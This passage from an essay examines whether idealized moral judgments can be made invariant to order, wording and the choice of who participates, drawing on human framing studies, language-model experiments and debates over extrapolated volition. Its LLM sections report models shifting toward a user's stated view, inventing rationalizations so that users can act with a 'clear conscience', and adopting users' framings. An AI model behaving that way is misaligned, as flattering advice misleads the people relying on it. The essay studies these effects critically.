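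Each participant rated two versions of the trolley problem on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In Switch, someone diverts the runaway vehicle onto the side track. The other case was either Push, the footbridge case, or Drop, in which a trapdoor replaces the push. Half the participants saw Switch first. The order had a large effect on how many people gave both cases the same rating:

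| Cases rated the same | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |

Order affected the ratings of Switch most. Its average rating was 3.2 (mildly good) when it came first and 4.2 (just on the bad side of neutral) when it came second. The ratings of Push and Drop changed by only 0.3 and 0.5.

Philosophers were about as susceptible to order effects as everyone else, and the sample was large enough that a small difference would probably have shown up. Those who claimed expertise on these problems, or a stable opinion beforehand, were no less susceptible. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The shift among the other philosophers was smaller, from 42% to 52%, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman caution against reading much into the difference.

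They also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others. They were less likely to rate the two cases the same, but the order affected them as much as it affected the others.

The study also tested wording. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. When the options were described by how many would "die", 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when they were described by how many would "be saved". Among the others, the figures were 83% and 43%. These results combine the disease scenario with a similar one about a nuclear accident. Everyone then saw a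 second scenario with the opposite wording, and their answers moved towards those of people who had seen that wording first. The order effect thus partly masked the framing effect, so an evaluator who tested only the second answers would have underestimated the effect of wording.

#### Could the philosophers have been learning?

Horne and Livengood object that most research of this kind records people's judgments as they go through the cases. Someone who sees Push before Switch may notice something that legitimately bears on Switch. Someone who sees Switch first rates it without that help. She may change her mind about Switch when she reaches Push, but her earlier rating has already been recorded, so she seems to distinguish two cases that she now thinks are alike.

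Schwitzgebel replies that experts were unlikely to learn anything from such a brief experiment that would justify changing their view. The experiment's examples are among the most famous in moral philosophy, and 77% of the philosophers said they already knew both trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, the principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. The reply seems right about many of the participants, since a professor of ethics has very likely considered the footbridge case before.

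A better way to answer the objection is to ask for a judgment after everyone has seen both cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did this by asking participants whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect. In their 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first accepted it, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. In their 2015 study, the effect disappeared, with figures of 59% and 62%. They point out that only 66 philosophers took part under conditions similar to the original ones, too few for a proper comparison.

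The study therefore gives strong evidence that order affects experts' judgments of particular cases, but much weaker evidence that it affects the principles they hold after seeing all the cases. An evaluator of idealized values cares most about the effect on principles, because *V(s)* is what people value at the end. Researchers could easily ask participants to rate every case again after seeing them all.

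### Language models and the last word

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for order effects in 48,000 simulated conversations with four language models that newer ones have since surpassed. The conversations drew on 200 dilemmas without an obvious right answer, such as whether a user with a small budget should buy supplies for a charity event from a shop whose goods come from sweatshops. The user gives one reason for the action and one against, in either order, and then asks what to do. One of the four models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored all the advice, including its own, from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do).

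Changing the order of the reasons reversed the advice in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. The models tended to favour whichever reason came last, like the judge who moves halfway, but this was statistically significant only when the two reasons came in separate messages. When both were in one message, order made little difference on average.

Some of the switches may be due to chance. Tennant and colleagues used only one random seed per model because of the cost, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva saw verdicts change in 4% to 13% of dilemmas when they altered nothing. But chance can't easily explain why the switches favoured the last reason, since random variation should favour the first just as often.

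The difference between one message and two also makes the result harder to interpret. When the reasons came separately, the model replied to the first before it saw the second, and its reply became part of the conversation. Reversing the reasons therefore changed the model's earlier reply as well as the order of what it read. This is closer to changing a person's sequence of experiences than to swapping two paragraphs in a briefing. Tennant and colleagues also acknowledge that a user might raise a point later to get the model to change its answer, in which case the order is a clue to what the user wants.

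#### Is the test free of values?

Tennant and colleagues call their analysis "values-agnostic" because it checks only whether a verdict stays the same, not whether it is correct. This is an advantage, since a model can pass whether or not it favours buying the supplies. But they decided in advance that the verdict should not depend on the order of the reasons, whether the reasons come in one message or two, or the user's stated view. Each of those decisions is a value judgment, and some are easier to defend than others.

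They compare a model whose verdict changes with the order of presentation to one that says 3 + 1 = 4 but 1 + 3 = 5. This assumes that weighing reasons is like addition. In subtraction, order properly changes the answer, as with 3 − 1 and 1 − 3. The comparison with addition is fair when a single message gives two reasons, because the model has both available and neither depends on the other. It is less clearly fair when the user responds to advice along the way.

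Spreading the reasons over two messages changed which side the models took in 10% to 24% of cases. One extra message seems morally irrelevant. But anyone who believes in idealized values would find it awkward to treat duration as irrelevant in general, since we give people more time to reflect because we expect it to change some of their conclusions.

The irrelevance of the user's stated view is the most disputable of the three. When the user first said what they thought they should do, three of the four models shifted towards that view, by an average of 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Suppose a man asks whether to move home to look after his father, and says he thinks he should. One adviser may give his view some weight because she believes that people should live by their own values. Another may believe that the right answer is the same whatever he thinks. If we count every shift as a failure,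 we side with the second adviser.

Tennant and colleagues have other evidence that doesn't depend on this dispute. After users stated a view, the models were more likely to produce rationalizing language, including passages that seemed designed to let the user go ahead with a "clear conscience". Both advisers can object to such rationalizing. An adviser who respects the son's values could tell him that they count in favour of moving home, but shouldn't invent further reasons to make him feel better about it.

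## When do two framings say the same thing?

Even when everyone hears the same arguments in the same order, someone has to choose the words. Suppose a school governor is briefing the parents who must choose between the library and the pool. She could say that closing the pool would save £40,000 a year, or that it would end swimming lessons for forty children. Those sentences report different facts, so we expect them to have different effects. She could also say that 60% of families use the pool, or that 40% don't. These two sentences seem to report the same fact, so an evaluator would like to require that the choice between them make no difference.

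### Extensionality

Economists and philosophers call this requirement extensionality. It says that preferences should depend on outcomes, however someone describes them. Let *s* and *s′* be two specifications that are identical except that *s* uses the description *d*₁ where *s′* uses *d*₂. Then:

if *d*₁ and *d*₂ describe the same outcome, *V(s)* = *V(s′)*

Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1982 that extensionality is so elementary a part of rationality that we hardly notice it. But it applies only to people who know that both descriptions fit the same outcome, or who could easily work it out. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother. His preferences were unlucky rather than irrational, because he didn't know that Jocasta was his mother.

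The best-known violation comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked people to imagine a disease that is expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read about lives saved and another about lives lost:

| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Chose certainty |
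|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | One chance in three that all 600 will be saved, two in three that nobody will | 72% |
| Lives lost | 400 people will die | One chance in three that nobody will die, two in three that all 600 will | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, so the two certain programmes have the same outcome, and the two gambles are also equivalent. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people avoid risks when they think about gains and take risks when they think about losses. Readers who see "saved" tend to compare the outcomes with everybody dying and count survivors as gains, while those who see "die" tend to compare them with everybody living and count deaths as losses.

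If a reflection process did this, we couldn't tell from *V(s)* what its participants think about gambling with lives. But as Mamou pointed out, we can accuse them of inconsistency only once we have agreed that the two wordings describe the same outcome. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400. A reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and take "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. On those readings, the certain programme is better in the first version than in the second. More than thirty years after the original experiment, researchers still disagreed about what its participants had understood. David Mandel reported in 2014 that the effect disappeared when he put "exactly" in front of the numbers, but two years later Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin found that it survived their own attempts to remove the ambiguity.

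#### Rewriting without changing the facts

Keeping the facts fixed is harder with longer texts. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote thousands of hard decisions from medicine, law and everyday ethics in ways meant to preserve every fact. The rewrites reversed an average of 28.6% of language models' decisions.

Some of these reversals may be reasonable. One rewrite changes "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate", so a moderator who reads only the second description doesn't learn that the post is harmful. Other rewrites present the consequences of one option as immediate and those of the other as distant. These had their largest effects in medical triage, where they reversed between 55% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model. But in triage, how soon a patient will suffer is a medical fact. A language model rated the rewrites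 highly for preserving the facts, and human raters largely agreed, but a triage nurse might have rated them lower.

Hwang and colleagues also tested paraphrases meant to be neutral. In one comparison, these reversed about a fifth of decisions, while rewrites that appealed to different values reversed 36% to 47%. The reversals caused by paraphrases are better evidence of a fault, because hardly anyone would defend them.

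### What a speaker's words give away

A listener can learn different things from two sentences that are true in exactly the same circumstances. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie distinguished two kinds of equivalence. Descriptions are logically equivalent if each implies the other. They are information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from the speaker's use of one rather than the other.

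A half-full glass is also half empty, but people don't choose between those phrases at random. Sher and McKenzie had participants pour half the water from a full cup into an empty one, then asked them to set aside either the "half-full" or the "half-empty" cup. Those asked for the half-empty cup were more likely to pick the one that had started full, because the phrase suggested to them that the cup had been fuller before.

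The school governor's choice of sentence may also be evidence of whether pool use has been growing. Suppose she is twice as likely to mention the 60% who use the pool when use is growing as when it is shrinking. A parent who thought growth and decline equally likely should then double the odds of growth on hearing that sentence, which raises its probability from 50% to about 67%. The Bayesian used the same arithmetic for the leaking pool. A parent who becomes keener on the pool has responded sensibly to evidence, even though the other sentence would also have been true.

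The remedy, as with the order of a list, is to choose at random. If the governor tosses a coin to choose her sentence and tells the parents so, the wording no longer gives them a reason to change their minds. Any remaining effect is much easier to call a fault. The parents might still infer something from the wording out of habit, but supporters and opponents of the pool can both recognise that as a mistake.

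### Can one act deserve two rankings?

José Luis Bermúdez, a philosopher, has a more radical objection to extensionality. In *Rational Framing Effects* (2022), he argues that someone can know that two descriptions fit the same act and still rationally rank it differently under each. His example is Macbeth, who has these preferences:

taking the throne bravely > doing his feudal duty > murdering the king

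Macbeth prefers bravely taking the throne to backing down, and backing down to murdering the king, even though he knows that bravely taking the throne is murdering the king. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. Maurice could escape his cycle by describing his options more finely, but Macbeth has only two options, and his ranking includes one of them twice under different descriptions.

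According to Bermúdez, the wording in the disease problem merely triggers a response, while each description of Macbeth's choice draws attention to something true that gives him a reason, such as the ambition he would satisfy or the guest he would kill. Bermúdez thinks a rational person making a complicated decision can respond to both framings and may end up with conflicting rankings.

In a reply published with the article, Sarah Fisher argued that defining preferences over framed outcomes does not make the people who hold them rational. This seems right about Macbeth's final preference. Someone who knows that both descriptions fit the act can weigh the ambition for it and the murder against it together, whichever description he is using. He may well be torn, but he still has to go into the king's chamber or stay out. Anyone who keeps both rankings can also be exploited. If Macbeth would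 pay a pound to switch from murdering the king to doing his duty, and another to switch from doing his duty to taking the throne, he loses two pounds and is back to murdering the king.

Neil Levy, another commentator, defended framing effects differently. He argued that framing can work as implicit testimony, and that a rational person changes their preferences in response to testimony. This is close to Sher and McKenzie's point and leaves extensionality intact, because the listener has learned something about the outcome.

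Bermúdez's argument is more persuasive about the middle of reflection than about its end. Participants who hear an act described only as bravery, or only as murder, may never think of the reason that the other description would have brought out. An evaluator should therefore show them several framings and expect their views to change. Once they have all the framings in mind, though, it is hard to see why the output should depend on which one the final question uses.

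### Killing and letting die

Some pairs of descriptions seem to differ only in wording but describe different acts. "Killing" and "letting die," for example, usually describe two different things a person might do. Other pairs do differ only in wording. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) describes an experiment in which people were more willing to divert a runaway trolley when asked about saving the five workers than when asked about killing the one, although a single pull of the lever does both.

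Philosophers disagree about whether the difference between killing and letting die matters morally. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), James Rachels imagined two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, but his cousin slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith and concluded that the difference is not in itself important. Philippa Foot imagined rescuers who are driving to save five people. In her view, they may drive past one person who also needs help, but they may not drive over one who is trapped on the road, even though one person dies and five live in both cases.

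Shelly Kagan argued in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) that a pair of cases like Rachels's can't settle whether the difference between killing and letting die ever matters. If we infer that it never matters because it doesn't matter in the bathroom, we assume that it adds the same amount of badness everywhere. But it might matter only in combination with something else, such as a decent motive. So an evaluator who finds that people treat killing and letting die alike in one scenario shouldn't assume that they ought to do so in the next.

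The evaluator cannot appeal to consensus either. Demaree-Cotton tabulates answers from Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 study, which asked participants whether saving people by actively killing one person is morally worse than saving them by letting one person die. Between 44% and 59% of each group said it is, including 56% of philosophers with doctorates in ethics. Requiring *V(s)* to stay the same when we replace killing with letting die would overrule about half of the participants.

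#### Measuring omission bias despite the disagreement

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tried to measure a preference for doing nothing without deciding which outcomes are best. In one scenario, you have hit a deer with your car, and it is lying on the road in pain. A friend who knows how to put it down humanely is with you. In one version, the friend is waiting for your instruction, and you decide whether to give it. In the other, the friend is about to put the deer down, and you decide whether to stop them.

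| Your answer | Friend is waiting | Friend is about to act |
|---|---|---|
| No | The deer goes on suffering | The deer dies quickly |
| Yes | The deer dies quickly | The deer goes on suffering |

Someone who wants the deer put down will answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who objects will answer "no" and then "yes", both of which count as consistent. Two "no" answers count as omission bias, because the respondent does nothing each time and so accepts opposite outcomes. Two "yes" answers count as action bias.

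Lee and colleagues wanted scenarios on which thoughtful people might disagree, so they had a language model answer each one as a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. They kept a scenario only if at least one of the five preferred one outcome in both versions and another preferred the opposite. This left 218 of the 657 pairs.

Eight models, all since superseded, then answered without playing any role. On average, they said "no" to both questions in 30% of pairs, ranging from 6% to 55%. The model with the lowest rate of omission bias also had the highest rate of action bias, 23%, so its low score partly reflected a tendency to intervene.

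This design separates a preference for inaction from a disagreement about outcomes, such as whether the deer should die, but not from a belief that actions and omissions differ morally. Suppose someone says, "I won't order a killing, but it isn't my place to stop my friend from killing." That is a recognisable moral position, and the benchmark records it as bias. The researchers made the same assumption when they chose the scenarios. They reasoned that anyone who applies a moral view consistently will favour the same outcome in both versions, so they disregarded the imaginary Kantian's answers whenever both were "no". Many Kantians would reply that their view concerns what they do as well as what happens.

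The two versions also differ in more than wording. A friend who has already decided to put the deer down may have judged that it can't recover. In another example from Lee and colleagues, a surgery is already scheduled, which suggests that a doctor recommended it. Inaction also always corresponds to the answer "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" would appear to prefer inaction.

A stricter test of wording would keep the friend's plans the same and change only the question. An evaluator could ask "Will you stop your friend?" and then "Will you let your friend go ahead?" Someone who answers "no" to the first should answer "yes" to the second, whatever they think about acts and omissions. The test would also expose a habit of saying "no", because a respondent with that habit would answer "no" to both questions.

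### How much do framings change moral judgments?

Sinnott-Armstrong argues that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without support from other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton replies that the existence of framing effects doesn't establish this by itself, because we have to know how likely it is that someone would have judged differently under another framing.

She estimates this from the difference between groups. In one experiment, Nick lies to a buyer about a defect in his car. Among participants who first read a version in which the buyer is a stranger, 88% rated the lie as worse if told to a friend, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. From this 22-point difference, she estimates that a randomly chosen participant had a 22% chance of answering differently in the other order. Across the thirty statistically significant effects in her survey, the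 average chance of giving the same answer is about 80%. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45% probability of error is too high for justification. She thinks 80% is probably good enough for an intuition to count as justified until we find a reason to doubt it.

Her reply succeeds against the claim that framing makes moral intuitions little better than coin tosses. But an evaluator can't use the 80% as a measure of reliability. First, the difference between groups gives only the minimum share of people who would switch answers, because switches from yes to no cancel out switches from no to yes. The results for Nick's lie are compatible with anything from 22% to 46% of participants switching. Second, people who would answer the same way under both framings may be wrong both times. When someone's answers differ, we know only that one of them is wrong, so if both framings are equally common,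 20% of people switching guarantees errors in only 10% of judgments.

Demaree-Cotton's survey also contains little evidence about wording, because nearly all its entries concern order effects, which she follows Sinnott-Armstrong in counting as framing effects. The exceptions change who acts. In one, 65% of participants thought that "you" may turn the trolley, but 90% thought that "John" may. Demaree-Cotton doubts that such changes are morally irrelevant, since readers know a good deal about their own motives and abilities and nothing about John's.

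She left out the disease problem because it asks people what they would choose, not what is morally right. That was reasonable in a paper about moral beliefs, but *V(s)* is often a ranking of outcomes, and asking which programme to choose is close to asking how to rank outcomes. By her method, the problem's result of 72% against 22% would mean that only half the participants would have chosen the same programme under both wordings.

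#### A later meta-analysis

*Valence Framing Effects on Moral Judgments* (2021), by Kelsey McDonald, Rose Graves and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong himself, pools a larger body of evidence on wording, from 146 experiments with 49,564 participants in total. The experiments compared descriptions in terms of good outcomes, such as lives saved, with descriptions in terms of bad ones, such as lives lost. When different people read the two versions, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). Correcting for journals' preference for positive results reduced it to 0.22.

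We can compare these figures with Demaree-Cotton's if we assume that opinion is evenly divided and people's leanings follow a bell curve. An effect of 0.50 then moves a net total of about 20% of people between yes and no, which happens to match her average, and an effect of 0.22 moves about 9%.

So a single change of wording probably leaves most moral judgments as they were. A reflection process, however, involves a great many wordings. Demaree-Cotton considers the possibility that several framings act on a judgment independently. If each has a 20% chance of changing it, the chance that at least one does so is:

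1 − 0.8ⁿ

This is 49% for three framings and 89% for ten. She points out that nobody had studied whether framings combine in this way. Their effects might cancel out if the organisers choose each phrase at random, but a briefing that always refers to lives lost will push its readers in the same direction every time.

### Passing one test and failing another

An evaluator who trains or selects for one kind of invariance may not get the others, as De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They trained a small language model on 156 dilemmas from novels such as *Les Misérables*. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for the ones it judged best. The hope was that a model that argued better would also judge better.

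On a separate set of ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the two options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% after. The share of its replies to everyday requests for advice that accepted the user's framing of the problem rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. When the model read accounts of the same conflict from both sides, it sided with the narrator both times in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after, so training barely improved this.

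The figures for accepting a framing come from the model's assessment of its own replies. A larger model found the behaviour in 54.3% of the original replies, so the level depends heavily on what counts as accepting a framing. The larger model's assessments also showed a rise, of 4.3 points. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran each version of the training only once, but two variants produced a similar split between order and framing.

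Showing the untrained model four selected examples had a more extreme effect. Reversing the options then changed only 2.1% of verdicts, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of replies. The researchers suggest that a model pressed for a verdict takes the easiest premise available, the one in the question. A committee could likewise choose the pool regardless of who speaks first because it has accepted the head teacher's assumption that nobody reads any more.

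Even invariance to order didn't carry over from one task to another. When the trained model compared arguments written by people, swapping their order reversed its preference in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9% before training.

### Showing people both wordings

An evaluator can test whether two wordings say the same thing by showing people both side by side and asking whether the difference is a reason to answer differently. The evaluator should first explain that a coin toss determined which wording each group saw, so that nobody treats the choice of wording as a hint. If hardly anyone on any side of the moral dispute cites the difference as a reason, the evaluator can defend requiring the same output for both without taking a side. If a substantial group does, the wording is a disputed choice.

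The two versions of the disease problem pass this test. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that people were typically puzzled when they saw that their answers conflicted. These people still felt drawn to the certain programme in one version and the gamble in the other, but they wanted their answers to agree. The pairs "harmful ideology" and "contested idea", and "killing" and "letting die", would fail because many people can explain why they think the difference matters.

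The test can go wrong when people cite a bad reason. Someone who believes redheads deserve deference will cite the speaker's hair colour, and a whole society can share such a prejudice. Participants can judge only by their current values.

People can also miss a good reason to distinguish two framings. In Britain, "consumer prices" and "retail prices" refer to two different indexes. A pension that rises with one may sound the same as a pension that rises with the other, but the difference can add up to a lot of money over a long retirement. An evaluator can ask a specialist to explain what each wording implies before anyone compares them.

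Asking people whether two framings differ morally may itself lead them to come up with reasons, since people who have to compare two sentences will look for a difference. Including some pairs that differ only in typeface would help show how often this happens. If 8% of people find a moral reason in the typeface, 10% finding one in the wording is only weak evidence that the wording matters.

Imagining the other version is no substitute for seeing both. Lee and colleagues told models to give a tentative answer, imagine the same case with the default reversed, and then answer the original question. The average rate of omission bias rose from 30% to 57%. But they also told the models to judge the imagined case afresh as a separate question, so nothing prompted the models to notice a conflict between their answers.

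Finally, people can compare only what they can hold in mind at once. Two runs of a fifty-year reflection might differ in millions of sentences. Participants could accept every pair of sentences as equivalent and still feel, after reading both transcripts, that one was written to persuade them.

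## Can the choice of starting population be irrelevant?

However fairly we word a briefing, somebody has to read it, and different readers may reach different conclusions. Suppose the school has 2,000 parents and consults 200 of them about the library and the pool. We could swap them for another 200, invite the pupils too, or wait a year and ask again. Each of these changes the starting population, but we would have to defend them in different ways, so it helps to split the choice into five parts:

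| Part of the choice | Two possible settings | What makes the difference irrelevant, if anything does |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | One random 200 parents, or another | Chance differences between samples are small |
| Membership | Parents only, or parents and pupils | Pupils have no claim of their own to take part |
| Date | This September, or next September | Neither year's parents have the better claim |
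| Weight | One vote per parent, or one per child at the school | Having more children there doesn't strengthen a claim |
| Copies | A digital mind and its copy count once, or twice | A copy has no claim beyond the original's |

### Drawing a sample

The choice of sample is the easiest to defend, because statisticians can calculate how far random samples are likely to differ. Suppose 60% of all the parents prefer the pool. In a random sample of 20, a majority will prefer the library about one time in eight. In a sample of 200, that will happen less than one time in 500. If two samples of 200 have opposite majorities, we have either been very unlucky or drawn one of them badly. Supporters of the library and the pool can both accept this reasoning, since every parent has the same chance of selection.

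This calculation is for a poll, where one parent's answer doesn't affect another's. In a reflection process people also persuade each other, so a sample that misses a few parents may miss an argument. If ten parents have a disabled child who needs the pool for physiotherapy, a random sample of 200 has about a 35% chance of including none of them. The organisers could reserve places for such parents, but they would then have to decide which experiences are relevant.

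Sampling also requires an agreed group to draw from. If the pupils should take part, a larger sample of parents gives a more precise estimate of the wrong percentage.

### Starting from everyone alive

Yudkowsky wanted to start from all living humans because he thought the programmers, whom he called "ordinary shmucks", deserved no bigger vote than anyone else. He also wanted the boundary to be correctable, so that a majority of extrapolated humans could later extend citizenship to chimpanzees, for example.

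Arbital gives three reasons for not including other mammals from the start. The first is that we might be wrong to give them a say, and including them could make the mistake permanent. If humans would care about animals after enough reflection, humans' idealized values will protect animals anyway. The second is that extrapolated animals might have horrible preferences, such as ruling as god-emperors over other, suffering animals. The third is that leaving animals out starts no political fight, because animals don't fund the project or get angry at people who try to take over the world. "Everyone alive" is also a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to settle on it without negotiating.

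Similar reasoning excludes the dead. The living can vote to include the physicist Leo Szilard if they think it fair, and if they don't, he "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". Young children and uncontacted tribes are powerless too, but Arbital includes them. It argues that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, that these people will live in the future the process shapes, and that their relatives might object.

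Arbital admits that the first two reasons, taken alone, would justify far too much. The programmers could use the same reasons to extrapolate only themselves, since including the rest of humanity might also be wrong and its extrapolated wishes might also be horrible. The argument therefore depends mostly on the political reason.

A commenter on the entry points out that this reason doesn't lead to equal votes. If the aim is to avoid conflict, we should give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to fight the project. Equal votes would take much influence away from researchers, investors and regulators. I think the commenter is right, and that only fairness can justify giving a baby the same vote as an investor. But someone who appeals to fairness has to explain why a powerless baby counts and a powerless chimpanzee doesn't. There may be a good explanation, such as the life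 the baby will go on to lead, but it is one of the moral claims in dispute.

### Would people who care about animals protect them anyway?

If the first of Arbital's reasons were right, it would hardly matter whether animals took part, because humans would reach the right view of them anyway. But a defender of men-only elections in 1900 could have argued similarly that men who cared about women would protect women's interests. Some men did, and all-male parliaments eventually gave women the vote, though until then how well the law treated women depended on what men happened to value.

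The argument is stronger for idealized humans than for those voters, because reflection corrects ignorance. Someone who eats pork because they think pigs barely feel pain may change their mind after learning more. But another person might know everything about a pig's pain and still not care, so the argument fails when people exclude animals out of indifference.

Arbital's own account also implies that the choice affects the output. If only humans vote, people who love animals must spend some of their influence on protecting them, which leaves them less for everything else. The account treats this as fair. It may be, but the result would be different if animals had their own votes.

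The entry also considers what it calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose 90% of people would still approve, after any reasonable extrapolation, of creating artificial people and hurting them. The artificial people don't exist yet, so they have no vote. Arbital suggests letting the extrapolated contributors to the project, weighted by their contribution, approve or reject the result. If they reject it, the process runs again without the parts of people's extrapolated wills that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down.

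This check is useful only if the contributors might disagree with humanity as a whole, so anyone who wants it believes that the choice of population matters. In 2004, Yudkowsky was more willing to accept a bad result. He thought there was a real possibility that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, but he considered it dangerous to adjust the process to rule this out.

Perhaps the process could correct its own starting population. We could ask the extrapolated humans who should have taken part, run the process again with that group, and repeat until the answer stops changing. But Yudkowsky recognised that different starting definitions might lead to different "self-consistent attractors". His response was "okay. Whatever", so long as we end up somewhere nice to live, but someone still has to judge what counts as nice.

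### Why a vote can't settle who may vote

Suppose a school's 2,000 parents vote on whether its 1,000 pupils should have a say, and reject the idea by 1,200 to 800. If the pupils had also voted, and all of them had wanted a say, the proposal would have passed by 1,800 to 1,200. Each electorate would therefore vote to keep its own membership. We could hold an earlier vote on who may take part in this one, but we would first have to decide who may take part in the earlier vote, and so on.

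Political theorists call this the boundary problem, a name Frederick Whelan gave it in 1983. Robert Dahl had complained in 1970 that the great political philosophers almost totally neglected it, and in 2007 Robert Goodin called it the problem of "constituting the demos" (the demos is the people who rule). Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* gives the example of Northern Ireland, where an old-style unionist and an Irish nationalist could both be sincere democrats and still disagree about where to hold a referendum. The unionist might want it held in the whole United Kingdom, or in Northern Ireland alone, and the nationalist would dismiss both boundaries as gerrymandering.

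Whelan concluded that democratic theory can't solve the problem of who should vote. Arrhenius disagrees. He distinguishes democracy as a method of making decisions from democracy as an ideal of fairly distributed power. We don't have to use the method to decide who votes, because we can base that decision on the ideal that justifies using the method. A utilitarian, for instance, would give votes to whichever group's voting would produce the most welfare. This ends the regress, but only by relying on a moral view that other people reject.

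#### Everyone affected, or everyone subject to the law

Arrhenius's favoured ideal is the all-affected principle, which gives people influence over a decision in proportion to how much it affects them. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute much of its appeal to its simplicity. The principle explains what was wrong with siting Barsebäck, a Swedish nuclear plant, less than 40 kilometres from Copenhagen. The Swedish parliament controlled the decision, and the Danes had hardly any say, though they might have suffered most from an accident.

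The principle gets complicated when we ask which effects count. My neighbour's choice of bedtime reading may disgust me so much that it ruins my week, but I shouldn't get a vote on it. Arrhenius therefore wants a measure of which effects entitle people to a say, and he would base it on our considered moral judgments. For a reflection process, the measure would then depend on the judgments of people who haven't yet gone through it.

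Goodin also pointed out that whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes. He proposed including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. If an AI is going to determine the whole future, that means all of humanity, a great many animals and everyone who might ever be born. If the output is a recommendation to keep the population small, most of those possible people will never exist.

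Miller (2020) argues in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that having interests at stake doesn't generally entitle you to a vote. Job candidates, for example, have a strong interest in who gets the job. They are entitled to proper consideration by the selection committee, but not to a seat on it. For governments, Miller prefers the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote to the people the law binds and coerces. He adds that this principle doesn't solve the whole problem, because applying it requires already knowing which territory and issues the government should control.

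Miller's distinction between consideration and a vote is useful here because we can consider a pig's interests without working out what a better-informed pig would want. But if we owe animals consideration, they should get it whether or not the participants care about them. When only humans take part, animals get it only if the humans want to give it or the specification requires it. The designer must either decide that animals matter by adding that requirement or let the participants decide by leaving it out, and neither choice can be defended on neutral grounds.

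### When to ask, and how much each person counts

"Everyone alive now" refers to a different group every second. Starting the process a minute later would replace at most a few hundred people, and nobody could reasonably complain as long as the organisers didn't pick the minute to include an ally. Starting in 1800 would have given us an entirely different population. A designer in 1800 could have defended "everyone alive now" with the same reasons of fairness and simplicity, so those reasons support the rule without favouring either population. The choice between 1800 and today is irrelevant only if reflection removes the differences between the two populations.

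The starting date matters for individuals too. Yudkowsky worried that the mind of a six-month-old contains no wish to become an ordinary adult, so extrapolating it entirely on its own terms might produce a super-infant. He suspected that humanity would want children to grow up before choosing where to go next, but that preference is other people's judgment about what is good for a child.

The requirement to treat names alike supports equal votes only after we have decided who takes part and that no difference between the participants matters. One parent might want extra votes for having three children at the school, and another for being wise. Yudkowsky strongly disliked weighting people by wisdom and kindness. If the programmers define wisdom, he wrote, they are "taking over the world by proxy". He would leave the definition to a majority of extrapolated humans, who would need some initial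 weights to vote on it.

### Should copies count separately?

If every copy of a digital mind gets a vote, a mind that makes a million copies of itself can outvote a city. Independence of clones, a property Nicolaus Tideman introduced to voting theory in 1987, seems relevant. It says roughly that adding a near-duplicate of an existing option shouldn't change which option wins, except that one duplicate may win instead of another.

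The Borda count lacks this property. It gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. If 60 parents prefer the pool and 40 prefer the library, the pool wins by 60 points to 40. Now suppose somebody splits the library into two options, one with a blue carpet and one with a green carpet, and everyone slightly prefers blue:

| | Pool | Library, blue carpet | Library, green carpet |
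|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ballots: pool, blue, green | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 ballots: blue, green, pool | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 140 | 40 |

The library now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about the pool.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, found the same weakness in a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm uses the comparisons to score each answer. The standard algorithm ranks answers by the average share of comparisons they win, much like a Borda count, so adding near-copies of an answer can distort the scores. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others, and prove that near-copies then make little difference. In a test on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the judges, near-copies changed the standard algorithm's scores significantly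 more than the new algorithm's.

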